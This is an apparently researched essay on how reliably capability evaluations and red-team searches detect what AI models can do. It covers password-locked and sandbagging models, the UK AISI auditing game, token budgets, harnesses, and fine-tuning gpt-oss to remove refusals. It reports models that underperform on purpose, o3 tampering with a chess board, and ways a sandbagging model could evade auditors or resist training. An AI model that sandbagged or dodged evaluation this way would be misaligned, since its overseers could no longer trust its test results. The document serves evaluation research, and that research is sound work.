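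A developer could search harder, using automated methods that look inside the model. But current models will misbehave on some inputs if anyone optimises hard enough, whether or not they are scheming. Nobody knows how often a similar model with no hidden aims would do so, but this rate, which Kaur calls q0, is probably high. The developer therefore can't be sure that the search would have caught a schemer if it finds nothing, and any terrible behaviour it does find may be a product of the search itself. Because the results need so much interpretation, a developer can also easily reach the conclusion it wants.

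The factor of 2 is a judgement, and the essay offers no measurement to support it. The reasons behind it are more useful than the number because they show why the developer would need to know how likely the search is to catch a schemer if one exists. They also show why artificial schemers are a doubtful way to measure this, since a real one might behave differently.

### Whether the argument applies to capabilities

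Most of these problems are much milder in a search for capabilities. If a model writes an exploit that works, it can write exploits, whatever its reasons. Evidence of motive is seldom so clear. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models played chess against a strong program, and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. The attempts show that o3 can think of tampering with the board, but not whether it had an aim of its own or took the task of winning too literally. The experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, though a model may make such moves simply because it plays badly.

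Testers looking for a capability can also ask for it outright, as often as they like, and a model that is trying to comply has no reason to show it only once in a million attempts. They can make a positive control by training the capability into a model. Redwood Research thinks two other safety arguments are much less uncertain than those based on behavioural red-teaming. One is that the model is unable to do serious harm, and the other is that the developer's controls would stop it even if it tried.

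But testers usually support a claim of inability with a failed search for the capability, and a search can fail because the model has a motive to hide what it can do. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't manipulate people. Realistic tests need human participants, which makes high detection power expensive. The tests also assume that the model is performing as well as it can. A scheming model might underperform deliberately, so the developer would need to know that the model isn't scheming before trusting the evidence that it can't manipulate anyone.

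Mahran formalizes this problem by describing an agent in terms of which inputs it can tell apart. A model that can tell apart everything its evaluator can, and perhaps more, can ignore some of the differences and answer as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test can distinguish the two, however long it lasts. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in the same way, because it has to give the same answer to any two inputs it can't tell apart, and an evaluator who tries both and can see the difference between them will notice.

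The theorem shows that a perfect imitation is possible, but not how likely a real model is to manage one. The model would have to know how its evaluator perceives the answers, and Mahran accepts that a sharper evaluator may catch an imperfect attempt. Redwood Research's argument therefore applies to a search for capabilities only if the model can hide what it can do and is inclined to. If a model is too weak to plan this, a failed search with high measured power is good evidence that it lacks the capability. For a stronger model, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests further training to draw the behaviour out. Mahran's theorem does not rule this out, because it treats a retrained model as a different agent, which may no longer be hiding anything.

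## Controlled experiments: searching for capabilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can make positive controls for a search by hiding a capability on purpose. They take a model that does a task well, train it to do the task badly unless a secret phrase is in the prompt, and give it to searchers who don't know the phrase. Typing the phrase shows that the ability is still there, so researchers know that a search that finds nothing has missed it. Testers who find nothing in an ordinary model can't check in this way whether they missed something.

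The same models stand in for models that sandbag, that is, perform below their real ability when tested. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. A sandbagging model could do the task but strategically gives poor answers in some contexts. The developer may be responsible, and Greenblatt and colleagues compare this case to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. The model may also sandbag in pursuit of aims it picked up in training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that sandbagging could happen by accident, for example if training a model not to refuse taught it to underperform quietly instead.

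A poor test result looks like inability, whatever its cause. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts deliberate underperformance with many other risks from misaligned models, in which the model is trying to do well at something.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues began this line of work in 2024, because researchers knew of too few natural cases of hidden ability to study them systematically. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The prompts otherwise came from the same mix, so only the password determined which level of ability the model showed.

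The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The locked models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To search for the hidden ability without using the password, the researchers fine-tuned each locked model (trained it further) on examples of the task done well.

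On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a multiple-choice answer does and is harder to memorise. In either case the training was far too brief to teach the subject, so a model that programs well after training on one worked example must already have been able to program.

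The locked model's performance with the password is the ceiling for judging the search. Fine-tuning came close to that ceiling on every task except explaining faulty code. On that task, the gap nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. The original demonstrations were correct, but the locked model probably could not reproduce them well.

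Testers may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on examples from a single domain, such as one category of maths problem, and tested them on the others. This usually unlocked the other domains, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, however, the results varied by domain. Training on a domain that had not been locked was much less effective.

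### When good demonstrations are lacking

A model's hidden abilities may exceed those of anyone available to demonstrate the task. To imitate this, Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. After training on them, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability, and adding more demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which drew out some dangerous capabilities by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

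Testers who can't write a good answer may still recognise one. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. In one version, the researchers had the locked model produce 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. Methods of this kind recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults, but did worse on maths. The locked maths model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that hardly ever solved a problem, so it had few successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text.

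Taylor and colleagues warn that a sandbagging model could exploit this weakness by failing so consistently that it never produces a success for training to reward. In these experiments, fine-tuning detected hidden capabilities well when testers had even one good demonstration that the model could imitate, and less well when they could only mark the model's own attempts.

### Hiding a capability more firmly

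In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by using circuit breaking, a form of training that pushes a model's internal activity away from its original state. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still elicit the hidden capabilities. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its parameters, failed on the circuit-broken models.

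In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) tried a more precise edit on 48 models. They started from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and used four methods to make them answer science questions badly: instruction, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. At each layer of the network, they measured the average difference between a model's internal state when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. This difference gave them a direction. While the model was underperforming, they then reset its state along that direction to the honest value at a single layer.

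This recovered at least 70 per cent of the lost accuracy in 28 of the 33 models that did not use circuit breaking. It succeeded on none of the 15 circuit-broken models, where the median recovery was about 2 per cent. Tan and colleagues explain that most of the 33 models first detect that they should underperform and only later select an answer, so an edit between those steps can change the outcome. Circuit breaking alters the whole internal state at many layers, and no single edit can come between the two steps.

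Tan and colleagues then stored the internal traces that the password leaves in a model and replayed them while the model answered without the password. This restored the full capability in all 30 password-locked models, including the circuit-broken ones. Traces from a wrong password of similar form worked about as well. The paper's proof implies that replaying a phrase's traces has the same effect as typing the phrase, so a tester could have unlocked these models by typing the wrong password. More strings could open the locks than their makers had intended, and trying many odd strings might have opened them by luck.

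Neither method is a search in this section's sense, because both start from examples of the model behaving honestly, which an auditor who doesn't know the key doesn't have. Tan and colleagues leave doing without such examples to future work. Niyigaba and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because an auditor would first have to know which answers were honest. They compared how attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, worked together when a model answered honestly and when a prompt told it to underperform. They then switched off the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. In all four models they tested, this recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and it lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points.

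The results on circuit breaking still show how badly a positive control can mislead. Suppose an auditor had a version of the single-layer edit that needed no key but had the same success rates. Its detection power, measured on the 33 ordinary models, would be about 0.85. If a new model had a 30 per cent chance of having the capability, a failed search would appear to lower that to about 6 per cent. But if the developer had used circuit breaking, the search would almost certainly have failed whether or not the model had the capability, and the chance would still be close to 30 per cent.

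### The UK auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. A real auditor doesn't know this and may suspect a model that is simply weak. In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published the results of a game that tested auditors without that knowledge.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three were benign. The red team trained the models to resist detection and gave some of the benign ones odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size received the models and their test scores without knowing which ones underperformed. It also had a small model it knew to be benign, for comparison. To win, the blue team had to put at least 90 per cent probability on sandbagging for each of the two underperforming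 models and at most 50 per cent for each of the others, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

The teams first played a trial game with simpler models and 40 person-hours of auditing, in which the red team made only a minimal effort to win. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase of the final game. It could not train the models, but it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team judged one of the five models correctly. It strongly suspected all three benign models and reported that it was confident that only Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, should be deployed.

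Most of the blue team's errors came from prompting. The team expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagging model's scores much more than a benign model's. But Cedar improved less than some benign models, and even unrelated prompts sometimes raised benign models' scores. One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the blue team's own comparison model, padded to look larger. Because the team expected more of a model that size, it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious and put the probability of sandbagging at 95 per cent.

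The probes gave better evidence, pointing strongly to deception in Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to some of the odd habits, and the blue team did not trust the results enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could now train them. It repeatedly trained the model under audit on one correct demonstration of a test question, written by a stronger model. The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

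| Model | What it was | After 160 hours, without training | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Training exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply, and helped clear Maple. However, the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its hacking score, so the blue team became less suspicious of Oak and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The team finished with two of five verdicts correct.

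After the game, researchers who knew the answers trained Oak on one demonstration of a hacking exercise, and its score rose by 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues think this would have persuaded the blue team, but warn that success in hindsight is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. Still, the blue team missed Oak without running this search, whereas in the first phase it tried many prompts on Cedar and none exposed it.

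Transfer between tasks also depended on how widely a model sandbagged. Training Cedar, which sandbagged more widely than Oak, on almost any one test raised its scores on the others, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found with models locked on several domains. Oak showed almost no transfer. If an auditor has demonstrations for only some dangerous tasks, training on them may not reveal a model's ability on the rest unless the model sandbags broadly.

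### Methods that worked on easier cases

Several methods that had worked well on earlier planted models did much worse here. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to the parameters of sandbagging models could raise their scores, and called this a reliable sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues had seen scores roughly double in models prompted to underperform. A variant of the method raised Cedar and Oak's scores by an average of 9 per cent on tests where they sandbagged and 4 per cent on tests where they did not. An auditor looking at a single test could easily confuse the two cases.

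Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also failed, although it had recovered locked capabilities in earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much more similar to the test.

Models that are merely instructed to do badly can do so in ways that are easy to detect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, told to underperform on multiple-choice questions, chose option E 31.8 per cent of the time and F 26.1 per cent. An auditor could spot this pattern without knowing the right answers, but the paper acknowledges that a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers as well as a normal score.

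### Recovering a capability and detecting that it was hidden

In the auditing game, training on one demonstration recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models, yet the blue team lost even though it had this method in the second phase. It lost partly because it lacked time, but also because the method was better suited to recovering a capability than to showing that a model had been hiding it.

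A developer who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous only needs to recover the capability. If training raises the model's score, the developer should use the higher score, whether the model had been sandbagging or nobody had found the right prompt. An auditor who wants to show that the model was sandbagging has to rule out the second explanation, and benign models often improve with training too. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, and it did the same for the blue team's trusted comparison model on a reasoning test. The blue team remained convinced that Baobab was sandbagging because its score had improved.

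In Kaur's terms, q1 is the chance that the method raises a sandbagging model's score, and q0 is the chance that it raises a benign model's score. A large gap between q1 and q0 is necessary when searching for sandbagging but not when searching for the capability itself, because a benign model whose score rises is also more capable than its first score indicated.

The size of an improvement is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking exercises after training on one demonstration but only 13 when the researchers supplied its trigger, so training had drawn out or added ability beyond what the lock concealed. The effect was more extreme in noughts and crosses, where most of the models won almost every time after seeing one winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves. Like Greenblatt's French-English dictionary,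 the demonstration supplied the answer. Testers can guard against this by scoring the trained model on problems that the demonstration does not solve.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers remove any sandbagging by training models on the task under test, rather than rely on detecting it. They still see a need for detection. Evidence that a model had deliberately misled its testers would cast doubt on its other results, including those on tasks for which nobody can write a good demonstration.

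Their evidence for the method is also weaker than its perfect record suggests. If we treat the two sandbagging models in the final game as positive controls, succeeding on both shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the detection power is at least 0.22. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models across both games and a single blue team can't support a quantitative estimate. Greenblatt's results make a higher figure plausible because the same method worked on different models and tasks, but those models were locked in much the same way.

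### What sandbagging does to a failed search

How far a cooperative control overstates a search's power depends partly on how common sandbagging is. Let s be the share of capable models that would sandbag. If the search has power a on those that cooperate and b on those that sandbag, its overall power is

(1 − s)a + sb.

Suppose one in five models with a capability would sandbag, and a search by prompting finds the capability in 90 per cent of those that cooperate and 10 per cent of those that sandbag. Overall, the search finds it in 74 per cent of the models that have it. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of having the capability, a failed search lowers that chance to about 10 per cent. A tester who assumed that every model cooperates would calculate 4 per cent.

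Better prompting has limited value. Even if it raised the power on cooperative models to 1, a failed search would still leave a chance of about 7 per cent that the model has the capability, all of it from sandbagging models. Fine-tuning that worked on 90 per cent of sandbagging models would lower that chance to 4 per cent, even with the power on cooperative models still at 0.9. These rates are invented, and s would be the hardest to measure, because experiments with planted models can measure how well a search works on sandbagging models but not how common sandbagging is.

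Sandbagging models are also overrepresented among the capable models that pass such a test. With the first set of numbers, they make up about 69 per cent of the capable models that the search misses, compared with 20 per cent of capable models overall. A developer who releases every model that passes would therefore release few capable models by mistake, but most of those would have hidden their capabilities.

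### How far planted cases stand for natural ones

Three differences could make planted abilities easier to recover than natural ones. First, a password lock can be a simple rule that the model applies to each prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues note that real models may hide abilities for other reasons, and in ways that depend on context with much more complexity. Second, their locked models had been trained to do the hidden task well, which may have kept the ability easy to elicit. Third, the weak answers given without the password came from a model trained to attempt the task, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on.

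One of their checks suggests that some locks were fragile. They trained locked models on the same kind of weak answers that the models already gave without the password. This slightly raised correctness on two of the four tasks, even though the training data contained no good demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested the objection that fine-tuning had hidden the original ability only superficially. They trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions, and locked some of them from the start of training. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data as it did for models locked afterwards. The result is somewhat reassuring, but a toy task with 32 functions is weak evidence of how a large model would hide knowledge of biology.

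Taylor and colleagues see the biggest difference from real sandbagging as their models' lack of any reason to underperform. The models had learned to give weak answers automatically in certain situations and had no stake in the outcome. A model that sandbagged to protect its own aims might resist training, for example by performing well when it judged that it was being trained and sandbagging elsewhere. It could also be easier to catch, because it might have to work out when and how to underperform, and testers could find that reasoning if the model wrote it down. Taylor and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that their success at recovering capabilities will carry over to real sandbagging, and they leave open whether it would be harder or easier to detect.

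Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied hidden knowledge in models that were not created for research. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on such subjects and chose 90 from those that a censored model answered least accurately. They then checked two of Alibaba's Qwen models against a list of more than 1,500 facts.

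Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers. One was to present the question as ordinary text for the model to continue, without the usual chat format. Another was to put examples of truthful answers on other subjects in the prompt, and the third was to fine-tune the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

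These results differ from the auditing game's in ways that support the concern about planted cases. Prompting was unreliable on Cedar but revealed a good deal of what the censored models were hiding. Training on unrelated tasks had not helped with Oak, while honesty training on unrelated subjects helped here. The censored models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, whereas the blue team failed to get the sandbagging models to reveal that they were sandbagging. These differences may be partly because the red team had trained its models to withstand an audit, and the Chinese developers probably had not.

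A failed search is hard to interpret in the natural case. The list of facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the censored model may never have known a fact that the search doesn't find. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones that they always refused. Researchers are therefore likely to study natural cases where the hiding is incomplete, because otherwise they would have no sign that the model had the knowledge. When a capability is planted, they can use the password to confirm that it is there, even if the model never reveals it otherwise.

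## Experiments that vary the search effort

Even without a planted capability, testers can check a search by repeating it on the same model with more effort. If the second search succeeds where the first failed, the model had a capability that the first search missed, so the model serves as a positive control for the weaker search. This method tends to overestimate how thorough the weaker search was, because testers don't count the capabilities that both searches miss.

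Testers can search harder by making more attempts, allowing more computation per attempt, improving the harness (the software around the model) or training the model further.

### Repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. If the model's true success rate was 0.3, a single run would have had a 70 per cent chance of missing the capability, and ten runs would have had about a 3 per cent chance (0.7^10).

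The true success rate may be far from 30 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes in ten runs are compatible with any rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the rate were 7 per cent, ten runs would miss the capability almost half the time. Whatever the true rate, three successes are enough to show that the model can complete this simulation. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It draws no conclusion about well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

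A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 runs. The model had changed, so more effort does not explain the rise. The rise may also be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about 37 per cent of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. A second simulation, which involves the technology that runs industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

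How much repetition helps depends on why attempts fail. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts across a set of tasks. If it has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt, it will solve about 97 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. If it always solves 30 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 30 per cent after ten attempts at each. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating the tasks.

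A model can also try several answers within one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, allowed up to 999 submissions per run on five benchmarks. The average gain over the first submission ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many fields. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't.

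Such feedback is fair if a real user would have it. Someone attacking a computer can see whether the attack worked, but someone with an obscure question usually has no answer key. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as with running code. They also credited each run with its best answer, which is appropriate for claims about what a model can do when someone can recognise success, but overstates what most users would get. When they instead counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

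### The computing budget for each attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may use in a run. This limit rarely mattered until late 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Many earlier models lost track of the task, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Newer models can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had correctly found that a small budget was enough for an older model would have been wrong to assume the same of its successor.

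McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison to seven benchmarks and 12 models. Their harness let a model continue past its normal memory limit by replacing earlier parts of the run with a summary. They measured how steeply the score was still rising at the largest budget, and counted the score as level if the slope was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Largest budget per run | Had performance levelled off? |
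|---|---|---|
| 71 separate cybersecurity tasks | 50 million tokens | No, for all ten models |
| 32-step network attack | 100 million | For two of five models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | No, for all six models |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | For the two oldest models; generally not for later ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | For most models |
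| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | Mixed, with no clear pattern by model |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | Yes, for all six models, within the usual 16,000 tokens |

Two models levelled off on the network attack. One was Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model that seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The other was the newer Mythos checkpoint, which completed most of the steps on average but not all. AISI reported in April that the earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) calls the other models' results lower bounds because their scores were still rising when testing stopped.

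Scores that are still rising with the token budget may not rise much further. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from about 7.3 million tokens, the largest in common use, to 10 million added only 1.3 points. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points, though the subset had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its cyber tasks raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size requires twice as large an increase in budget as the last.

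Small token budgets also distort which capabilities testers find. According to AISI, models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Ability can be measured as the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May.

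AISI deliberately kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that the measure stopped working. The low limit lets researchers measure the trend by comparing models from different years under the same conditions. However, it understates what each model can do, so the results are unsuitable as evidence that a model lacks a skill.

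The token budget per run also limits what repetition can achieve. According to AISI, no model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who split 100 million tokens into ten equal runs could therefore never see the attack completed, however many times they repeated the set. A single run with all 100 million tokens would have had a fair chance of completing it with Mythos Preview.

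On other tasks, splitting the budget works better. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting raised the share of questions solved from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, it made little difference on average and lowered the scores of three newer models. A language model graded the exam, so extra attempts gave the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer, but the researchers checked and found that grading errors did not drive the gain.

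A curve can flatten more because of the test's rules than because of the model's limits. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model gave much the same answer three times in a row. When models got no feedback, this rule ended at least 92 per cent of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Those runs had tokens left, so a larger token budget would not have helped, but a harness that pushed the model towards a new approach might have.

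### Harness and tools

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Scores depend on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

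The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap appears at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost) | Provider Adapter harness (cost) |
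|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The Provider Adapter cost less at every setting and found far more. If testers had reported only their spending, it would have been a poor guide to their search's detection power. Raising the reasoning effort would not have revealed the problem either. In the Standard harness, the last two increases added 4.5 and 3.4 points, which suggests that scores were approaching a ceiling somewhere between 60 and 70 per cent. With better memory, the model already scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest setting.

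The score of 99.9 per cent supports the claim that Astra can play these games almost perfectly, by the benchmark's measure, when it has the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The harness did not supply the answers, since it gave Astra no information about any game. The claim covers only small games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence.

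Astra's 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with other companies' models, because they all play through the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. The comparison that spread, 99.9 per cent against 7.8, mixes an improvement in the model with a change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had itself published that comparison without the caveat.

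OpenAI disputes that a generic harness is a fair basis for comparison. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later test of Astra supports OpenAI's explanation.

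An identical interface can still handicap some models more than others if it removes something their makers trained them to rely on. The Standard harness therefore ranks models only under its conditions. ARC Prize partly accepts this and will now publish both scores, clearly labelled, but it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

A red team looking for a dangerous skill should use the higher score, because a misuser will choose whichever harness works. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, and the model built its own map-readers, search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. Joint performance is the relevant measure for most misuse, since the misuser would also have a computer.

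### Training gpt-oss for the worst case

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues investigated how dangerous further training could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

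The researchers used reinforcement learning, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

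OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the trained gpt-oss could do no more than o3, it should also be below the threshold.

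In biology, training raised many scores substantially. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the trained model outscored the human experts. The trained model fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite training aimed at that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already freely available.

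In cybersecurity, training raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. This is some evidence that none of them could attack such a network successfully without help, but it doesn't show which came closest.

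The study's reasoning depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If testers had underestimated o3, a model that scored below it could still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also list ways their own search may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack.

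The study also used simple harnesses, which may matter most for the cybersecurity result. Many failures there came from general weaknesses that a better harness can sometimes make up for, such as poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up on good ideas too early. OpenAI later saw two memory settings change a score substantially on ARC-AGI-3, though with a different model and task. The study is therefore stronger evidence that extra training in hacking adds little than it is that no one could get more from gpt-oss by other means.

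Finally, the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss improved on them. Correcting this would strengthen OpenAI's claim that the release added little, but it would not show how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

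### Revealing a capability and teaching one

With enough training, testers could teach a model almost anything, and success would show what it can learn rather than what it could already do. In the experiments with planted capabilities, a single demonstration, too little to teach the hidden skill, was often enough to bring it back. The gpt-oss study is less clear. Rewarding the model for answering unsafe questions doesn't require teaching it any biology, so if it then answers them well, it must have had the knowledge already. But training on the specialist questions may have taught it something new.

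Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a browser. This also helps explain why it did not improve in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused and rarely gained anything from browsing. They think the model had already had so much general training in using tools that more tool training aimed at hacking could add little.

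Testers can check whether training taught the model a skill much as they check whether a prompt supplied the answer, by trying new problems and by giving the same training to a weaker model. They can also look at whether the training material contains the skill and how quickly the model improves. None of these checks is decisive, since a strong model may also learn a new skill faster than a weak one.

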